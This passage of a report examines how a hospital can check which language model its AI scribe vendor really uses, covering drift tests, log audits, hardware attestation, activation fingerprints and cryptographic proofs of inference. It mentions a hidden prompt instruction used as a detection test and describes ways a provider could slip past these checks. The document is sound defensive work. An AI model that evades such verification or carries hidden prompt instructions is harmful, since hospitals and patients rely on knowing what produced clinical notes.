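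The vendor is much better placed to run these tests because it sends requests directly to the model, knows its own instructions and sees the text before any editing. It could use IRIS to check its cloud connection against another trusted service and show the hospital the results. That might reveal a substitution by a reseller or cloud company, but it wouldn't protect Alder Valley from a substitution by the vendor. For that, the hospital would need records or technical proof, such as attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which model it loaded.

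### Checking whether the product has changed

The hospital can avoid most of these obstacles by comparing the scribe with itself. Gao and colleagues note that the reference can be the same service at an earlier date. The vendor's instructions, further training and template then affect both sides of the comparison, and the hospital doesn't need a copy of the model. The hospital can learn whether the scribe still writes notes as it did in January, but not the model's name.

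Services sometimes change within weeks. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The method finds prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied, so even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. It requires a temperature at or near zero, which Sonnet 5.5 doesn't accept.

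Alder Valley can do something simpler, which is to keep a fixed set of test visits and put them through the scribe on a schedule:

1. Staff record simulated visits, or the hospital stores real ones with the patients' permission. The set covers the main specialties and some difficult situations, such as background noise, a strong accent, or a patient who contradicts herself.
2. Clinicians list the facts that each note should contain and agree on what counts as a serious error. A wrong dose or a missing allergy would count, but an awkward sentence wouldn't.
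3. The hospital runs the whole set twice before relying on it. Differences between these two runs show how much the notes vary when nothing has changed.
4. Staff rerun the set every month and whenever the vendor announces a change. Reviewers score the new notes mixed in with some old ones, without knowing which are which.

Mixing in old notes helps show whether the reviewers' standards have changed. If the reviewers have become stricter since January, they will find more errors in the January notes too. The same check works for an AI model that scores the notes, since that model can also change. The hospital should also avoid letting the vendor keep the recordings, because the vendor might tune its product to them, perhaps without meaning to cheat.

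Because the test starts from audio, a worse score could come from the speech recogniser, the language model, new instructions, different settings or a router. The vendor could also replace the model without changing the score. The test measures changes in the notes, but the hospital has to ask the vendor what caused them.

Software can do a first check without clinicians. For example, the hospital could put 25 of the visits through the scribe ten times each in January and again in March, then apply Gao and colleagues' comparison to the two sets of notes. Clinicians would score the full set only if the text had changed. The comparison would probably detect a new model, but nobody appears to have measured how reliably it does so with scribes. It would also detect harmless changes, such as a new heading.

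### How many visits the test needs

Suppose 5% of the scribe's notes contained a serious error in January, and the hospital wants to know if the rate has risen to 9%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, and it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it treats the two runs as independent samples, the number of notes it needs in each run is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.05)²

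The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the error counts vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. The result is about 630 notes per run. At ten minutes a note, a reviewer would need about 105 hours for each run, which is a lot to ask every month.

Using the same visits in both runs helps, because some visits are difficult every time. A visit in which a patient lists 12 drugs in a noisy room may result in a bad note in both January and March. If the hospital compares the two notes from each visit, it can look only at the visits whose notes got better or worse.

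Suppose Alder Valley runs 300 visits and gets these results:

| | No serious error in March | Serious error in March |
|---|---:|---:|
| **No serious error in January** | 270 | 15 |
| **Serious error in January** | 3 | 12 |

Serious errors appear in 15 of the January notes (5%) and 27 of the March notes (9%). If the hospital treated the runs as independent, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 5.5% of the time, narrowly missing the usual 5% cutoff for significance. The paired comparison uses only the 18 visits whose result changed, of which 15 got worse and 3 got better. If the scribe hadn't changed, each direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would turn up less than 1% of the time.

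With this much overlap between the runs, the hospital would need about 290 visits for 80% power, less than half the original number. Pairing reduces the number only if errors tend to recur on the same visits, which is another reason to run the set twice at the start.

A monthly schedule brings back the problem of repeated false alarms. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year. After an alarm, the hospital could run a second test on different visits and contact the vendor only if that test also finds a rise. Both tests would then give a false alarm in only about 3% of years. However, a real problem would take longer to confirm, and the second test would sometimes miss it, so clinicians should hear about a large rise in dangerous errors straight away.

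### What vendors and hospitals can each measure

A test set measures how good the drafts are, but a hospital also needs to know whether clinicians catch their errors. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, August 2026) divides a scribe's performance into three levels and discusses who can assess each one. Two of the five authors work at Suki, a scribe vendor.

| Level | What a vendor can report | What a hospital can measure |
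|---|---|---|
| Technical: the speech recogniser and language model | The models and versions in use, the general approach to training, and known performance | Errors and omissions on standard test visits |
| Interface: the screens where clinicians review drafts | How the screens work and the reasons for their design, but rarely systematic evidence on usability | Whether clinicians in a simulation find and correct errors |
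| System: the clinic where people use the scribe | Usage figures and lessons from other customers | Time spent on notes, after-hours work, visit length and clinicians' opinions during a live pilot |

The vendor knows most about the technical level and least about what happens in a particular clinic. The model's identity is the item in the table that the hospital is least able to check by testing.

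The levels also help explain a bad result. If the scribe does well on recorded test visits but clinicians keep signing notes with errors, the review screen may make the errors hard to spot, or the clinicians may not have time to read the drafts. Changing the model wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

Biro and colleagues acknowledge that most American healthcare organisations may not be able to do their own technical testing. Unless regulators set standards or vendors publish their figures, these organisations will have to build that capacity or rely on results from vendors and academic centres. An academic centre's results would be better evidence, provided the centre tested the same version of the product with similar patients.

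Birch Lane could still run 20 test visits, which would take one reviewer a little over three hours. Twenty visits are far too few to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 9%. The clinic would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one serious error at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one, so whether it saw an error would tell it little about which rate was right. But it would probably notice if the notes had become half as long, or if the scribe had stopped recording the symptoms that patients said they didn't have.

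## Logs, audits and technical proof of which model ran

Alder Valley can use test visits to detect that the scribe has changed, and the vendor's records to check which model wrote a particular note. The vendor can keep these records for almost nothing and send them with every note. If the hospital doesn't want to rely on the vendor's word, it can pay for an outside audit, ask for proof from the hardware or from the model's calculations, or take over the connection to the model. These options cost more, and some depend on companies the hospital has no contract with.

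### Records the vendor already has

Every request from the vendor's software includes a model name, and the reply often does too. As of 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own services returned a model name with each reply. If the request used an alias, the returned name was generally the dated snapshot that the alias pointed to. A vendor that saves only its requests may therefore have a record of the aliases but not the snapshots.

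Cloud platforms varied more. Amazon Bedrock's general-purpose interface didn't normally include the model's name in its replies, so the vendor had to save the model ID it had sent. On Microsoft's platform, requests for OpenAI models used a "deployment" name, a label the customer made up, such as `scribe-main`. The customer could let Microsoft upgrade the model behind that label automatically, so a log of deployment names, like a log of aliases, might not show which model ran.

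Bedrock can also log the full text of each request and reply along with the model ID, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that this logging is off by default. CloudTrail, another Amazon service, records which account called which model, but not the text. It keeps these entries for 90 days by default, and a lawsuit over a harmful note could easily start after that, so the vendor has to arrange longer storage in advance.

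The cloud company's bill is harder to fake than the vendor's own logs because another company issues it. Bills normally break down usage by model. Suppose Alder Valley's clinicians produce 20,000 notes in a month, each using 5,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. The bill should show about 100 million input tokens and 16 million output tokens of Sonnet 5.5, which cost $360 at the September prices. The same usage of Haiku 4.5 would cost $180. But one bill may cover all the vendor's customers, and a vendor could use Sonnet for a hospital that checks and Haiku for one that doesn't. The bill is good evidence only if the vendor uses a separate account for each customer or somebody adds up every customer's notes.

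None of these records can rule out that the company running the model substituted another one, because that company produces both the model names and the bill. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which proposes a system for proving which model answered, argues that even a signed receipt is only a statement by the party the customer wants to check. That objection is fair if Alder Valley suspects Amazon, but the hospital has more reason to worry that the scribe vendor has quietly switched to a cheaper model, which Amazon has no obvious reason to help hide.

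### Tracing a faulty batch

These records are much more useful to the hospital if each note has its own. A useful record would contain the note's number, the time, the model ID requested, the model ID returned (if there is one), the cloud platform, the reasoning effort, and the versions of the vendor's instructions and the speech recogniser. Both model IDs matter because the model that answers isn't always the one requested, as with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

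Suppose Amazon's platform fails one Tuesday afternoon, and the scribe uses its fallback, Gemini 4 Neon, for three hours. On Friday, a cardiologist finds a wrong dose in one of Tuesday's notes. If the records identify the model used for each note, the hospital can review just the 380 Gemini notes, which would take about 63 hours at ten minutes each. Otherwise, it might have to review all 5,000 of the week's notes, which would take about 830 hours.

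The records also help the hospital check whether the model caused the errors. Its reviewers could compare the 380 Gemini notes with 380 others from the same week. If nine of the Gemini notes and one of the others contained wrong doses, the likely source would be Gemini or the vendor's instructions for it. If the rates were similar, the speech recogniser would be a more likely source, and the hospital would have to search more widely.

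The vendor should send each record on the day it produces the note. A vendor can still enter a false model ID that day, but it can't rewrite the entry after learning that a patient was harmed.

### An auditor who sees the records in confidence

A vendor may refuse to show Alder Valley its logs because they reveal its instructions to the model, its router's rules and perhaps other customers' data. An independent auditor could examine the logs under a confidentiality agreement and tell the hospital only whether they match the contract. The auditor wouldn't need access to Amazon's systems, because the calls are logged in the vendor's own account.

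The hospital would choose notes at random after the vendor produced them. The auditor would then find the matching calls in the cloud account itself rather than in a spreadsheet the vendor prepared. If the vendor secretly used Haiku for 10% of notes, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. If it did so for 1%, the chance would be only 39%, and the auditor would need about 300 notes to raise it to 95%. Checking 300 model IDs is much less work than having clinicians review 300 notes.

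A vendor could send a request to Sonnet just to create a log entry, then give the hospital a note written by Haiku. This would cost more than using Sonnet alone, because the vendor would pay for both models. If the vendor had switched on full-text logging, the auditor could catch the swap by comparing the logged reply with the draft in the record system. But the logs would then contain patient data, which the vendor has to protect and the auditor needs permission to see.

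The usual security certificates are a poor substitute for this kind of audit. Software companies commonly give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls and any other areas the company chooses to add, such as whether its systems process data correctly. The auditors test controls that the company itself has described. For example, they might check that somebody approved each change to the software, which could include a deliberate change of model. The standard criteria don't require them to confirm which model answered a request.

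HITRUST, a security certification widely used in American healthcare, added an AI assessment in late 2024 that focuses on threats such as tampered training data and malicious prompts. An assessor may well see a list of the vendor's models, but the list doesn't show which model call produced a given note.

The newer healthcare AI programmes mostly cover how an organisation manages its AI. URAC, an accreditation body, launched one for developers and users of healthcare AI in 2025. The same year, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with CHAI that is meant to lead to a voluntary certification. Both cover subjects such as oversight, monitoring and staff training. A hospital could meet these standards even if its AI scribe ran on a different model from the one the vendor named.

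Alder Valley could ask its vendor to add a control to the next SOC 2 audit: "The model ID logged for each note matches the customer's current schedule of models." The auditors would then have to test it. This might be the cheapest way to get an independent check, because the vendor is already paying for the audit and could give the results to all its customers.

### Attestation

An auditor checks a sample of past calls. *Attestation* is a signed statement from hardware about which code and model weights a machine has loaded, and a buyer can check it before sending any data. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area in a processor that the machine's owner can't see into or alter. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how to run a language model this way:

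1. The cloud company starts a virtual machine inside the protected area. As it starts, the hardware calculates a *hash* of the startup software. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one.
2. The startup software checks the rest of the disk, including the program that runs the model. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations, joins through a protected connection.
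3. The program calculates the hash of the model's weights and checks it against the expected value.
4. The program creates an encryption key inside the protected area, so that the buyer can confirm that its connection ends there and not at some other server.
5. The hardware signs a report of its measurements. The buyer checks the signature and compares the measurements with published values.

This works only if the program's code is public. The report shows which program is running, and anyone can then read the code to confirm that it checks the weights. The weights can stay secret.

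Attestation has little effect on speed. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without the protection. The protected version produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% fewer with a single request. The delay before the first token rose by 6 to 11 milliseconds, too little for anyone waiting for a visit note to notice. But leading models run across many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so the slowdown for them could be quite different.

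For an open model, anyone can download the weights and calculate the expected hash. Alder Valley can't do this for Sonnet 5.5 because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. For closed models, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as a label for one set of weights and checking that the hash of those weights never changes. The hospital would then know that the model was the same one as in January, but it would still need Anthropic to confirm that the hash belongs to Sonnet 5.5. Amazon would also have to offer the reports and publish the relevant software.

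In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a security chip measures each stage of startup and a server releases keys only if the measurements match. According to noze, the document describes itself as "just a sketch of our research".

The buyer also has to trust the company that made the chip. noze reports that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 protection, and a cloud company has physical access to its own machines. Song says the method is tied to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. Those two companies run the platforms that Alder Valley's scribe depends on.

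Even a perfect report would cover only the server that runs the model. The vendor's software sits between that server and the hospital, so the vendor could show Alder Valley a valid report for Sonnet but file a note that Haiku wrote on another server. To prevent this, the protected server could sign each raw reply, and the vendor could store the signed reply with the finished note. The hospital could then compare the two to check that only the formatting differed. Proofs calculated from the model's own numbers have the same limitation and would also need signed replies.

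### Fingerprints that need a copy of the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*. A different model produces different activations for the same text, so they can be used to identify which model ran.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations of the model's last layer. Once every 32 tokens, the provider compresses the 128 largest values into a 258-byte record. The checker runs its own copy of the model over the finished text and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the text because the checker can process it all in one pass instead of token by token. The comparison tolerates small differences because GPUs don't round identically every time.

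The records for an 800-token note would take up about 6.5 kilobytes. In tests on four open models, the method distinguished the models without error. It also detected hidden additions to the prompt, including a short instruction to praise tacos in every reply. The results were less clear for small changes in precision.

A more serious weakness is that a provider could have a small model write the note and then run the promised model over the finished text to produce the right fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this.

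Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid the problem by checking how the provider chose each token. In a common method of picking tokens, the software adds random noise to the model's score for every possible token and takes the highest total. The noise comes from a number called a *seed*, so a checker with the same model and seed can reproduce it. The test scores each token in the reply as follows:

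δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here c is the token the provider returned, and v is the one the checker would have picked. ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the noise, and T is the temperature. If the two tokens match, δ is 0. A small positive value probably comes from rounding, while many large values suggest a different model or different settings.

More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The test needed only 300 tokens, well under the length of one note, to be able to detect a model running at 4-bit precision almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, or up to about six notes. The provider doesn't have to compute anything extra, but it must share the seed and its exact method of choosing tokens.

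Both methods require the checker to have the weights. Karvonen and colleagues say outsiders can't use theirs to check closed models. Alder Valley couldn't use either on Sonnet, but Anthropic could use them to check its own service, and perhaps Amazon's.

That would be worth doing even if nobody is cheating. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault in Anthropic's service in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A log of model IDs would presumably have looked normal, because the fault didn't change which model was running.

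### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Cryptography can let a buyer check which model ran without having a copy of it. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider then calculates a proof that the committed weights produced that text. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the buyer learns nothing else about the weights.

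Until recently, proving which model produced a response was impractical. In early 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, an older system, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. The overhead has since fallen sharply. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally.

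FlashProve isn't ready for a scribe, though. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, reports that it handles 1,024 tokens at a time, while a visit at Alder Valley needs about 5,800. By default, each FlashProve proof also checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks them all, but by a looser standard.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running this model, and a 4,096-token request cost about 6.4 cents to prove.

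At that rate, a proof for one of Alder Valley's visits would cost around 9 cents, compared with 1.8 cents for Sonnet to write the note. The hospital wouldn't need a proof for every visit if the vendor committed to all its replies before learning which ones the hospital would pick. Proving one note in a hundred would then cost about 90 cents a day. So price is no longer the main obstacle for models of this size.

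The bigger obstacle is that these proofs need exact arithmetic, which ordinary AI software doesn't use. Sable's proofs therefore cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version to its customers. On two standard tests, the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals. Solberg intends Sable for auditors of open models. Each proof is over 100 megabytes and reveals a little about the weights. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely, and Alder Valley produces that many notes in a month.

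Song's system is meant to work with closed models running on their usual software. The prototype took about 103 times as long to prove a full reply as to generate it, even with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, so Song proposes proving 1% of replies. The system also checks only samples of the calculations in each reply. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The system would therefore catch a vendor that sends whole notes to Haiku, but not one that carefully mixes two models within a note.

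Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that proofs require by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only the calculations along a path through the model. The provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of Llama-2-7B, and the buyer could check a proof in about 12 milliseconds. But each proof includes the weights along that path, which a developer of a closed model may not accept. With *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider stores about a kilobyte per token and produces proofs only for randomly chosen requests. The provider would store 0.8 megabytes for one of Alder Valley's notes.

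As with attestation, somebody still has to connect the commitment to the name "Sonnet 5.5", and only Anthropic can do that credibly. A commitment also doesn't show that the model is good. Song cites an attack in which a provider commits to a model that looks large on paper but whose weights do almost nothing useful, and the provider's proofs would still be valid. To check a proof, the hospital would also need the exact request, including the vendor's instructions, so a confidential auditor might have to check it instead.

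### Calling the model from the hospital's own account

Alder Valley could avoid much of this by having the scribe call Sonnet through the hospital's own Amazon account. The vendor would still supply the software and instructions, but the hospital would own the logs and receive the bill. As the customer, it would also get notices of upcoming model retirements directly.

The hospital would pay about $360 a month for the model and could ask the vendor for a lower subscription price. It would also need a business associate agreement with Amazon that covers the service, which many health systems already have for other purposes. The vendor could still send some visits to another model through its own account, but the hospital would notice if it had 20,000 notes but only 15,000 calls.

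Vendors have reasons to refuse. If the hospital logged the full requests, it could read the vendor's instructions and see exactly what each note costs. The vendor would also have to support a different set-up for each customer. A large health system might get this arrangement, but Birch Lane almost certainly wouldn't.

### Berta and running the whole scribe

A hospital can also use an open-source scribe instead of a vendor's product. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed with Alberta Health Services, which runs public healthcare across the Canadian province. Clinicians use it through a web or mobile app, and it drafts notes in the same steps as a commercial scribe. The speech recogniser and the language model are separate, so a hospital can replace either one. For the language model, the hospital can use a hosted model through OpenAI or Bedrock, or run an open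 model on its own machines.

Alberta Health Services used a customised version from November 2024 to July 2025. In that time, 198 emergency physicians at 105 facilities used it for 22,148 sessions. Monthly sessions grew from 680 to 5,530, and the health system approved an expansion to 850 physicians.

Berta's running costs averaged less than $30 per physician per month, while Vaid and colleagues put commercial scribes at $99 to $600. The comparison is somewhat favorable to Berta because the $30 covers servers, storage and model use, but apparently not the staff who built and maintain the system. The physicians also averaged only about 14 sessions a month, and a family doctor might have that many visits in a day. Berta had no direct connection to the record system, so physicians had to copy and paste their notes. It also had no commercial support, and the pilot didn't formally evaluate note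 quality.

Even in this pilot, the health system got OpenAI's GPT-4o through an intermediary, the data company Snowflake. The health system knew far more about its scribe than Alder Valley does, but the paper identifies the model only as "GPT-4o", a name OpenAI used for several snapshots.

A hospital that runs an open model itself can verify exactly which model it is using. Its staff download the weights, calculate the file's hash and compare it with the developer's published value. Nobody can retire or replace the model without the hospital's involvement. But the hospital has to maintain the machines, choose the settings and decide when a newer model is worth switching to. The model may also write worse notes than a leading closed model would.

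Some large health systems have the staff for this kind of work. DHInsights' *Amid tech’s AI push, some health systems forge their own path* (2026) lists tools for searching and summarising charts at Stanford Medicine and Penn Medicine, and a scribe at Cleveland Clinic. But Cleveland Clinic built its tools with outside partners, so it may have to ask them the same questions Alder Valley asks its vendor.

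### The evidence compared

| Evidence | What it proves | Who could falsify it | Who holds it now | Cost and main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's logs and cloud bills | Which model the vendor requested for each note, and sometimes which one answered | The vendor, or the company running the model. A bill is harder for the vendor to fake. | The vendor, if it switched on logging and kept the results | Almost nothing. The vendor has to agree to share them. |
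| Confidential audit | That the logs match the contract for a random sample of notes | The company running the model, or a vendor willing to pay for two models if the auditor doesn't compare the text | Usually nobody, since standard security audits don't cover it | An auditor's time, or one extra control in an existing audit |
| Attestation | Which program and weights a server loaded | The chip maker, or somebody able to attack the hardware physically | Nobody in a typical scribe's supply chain | About 3% to 15% of speed in one small test. Closed models need the developer to confirm the hash. |
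| Proof from the model's calculations | That a particular model produced a particular text, with gaps that depend on the method | Very hard to falsify for a full proof. Fingerprints and sampled proofs leave some room for cheating. | Researchers and developers with prototypes | Fingerprints are cheap but need the weights. Full proofs take roughly 40 to 100 times as long as running the model. |
| Hospital's own cloud account | Which model the hospital's account called, and how often | The cloud company. The vendor could bypass the account, but the number of calls would be too low. | Hospitals that call models themselves | About $360 a month for Alder Valley. The vendor has to agree. |
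| Open model on the hospital's own machines | Exactly which weights are running | Only the hospital's own staff, or somebody who breaks into its systems | Hospitals with the staff to run one | Machines, maintenance and possibly worse notes |
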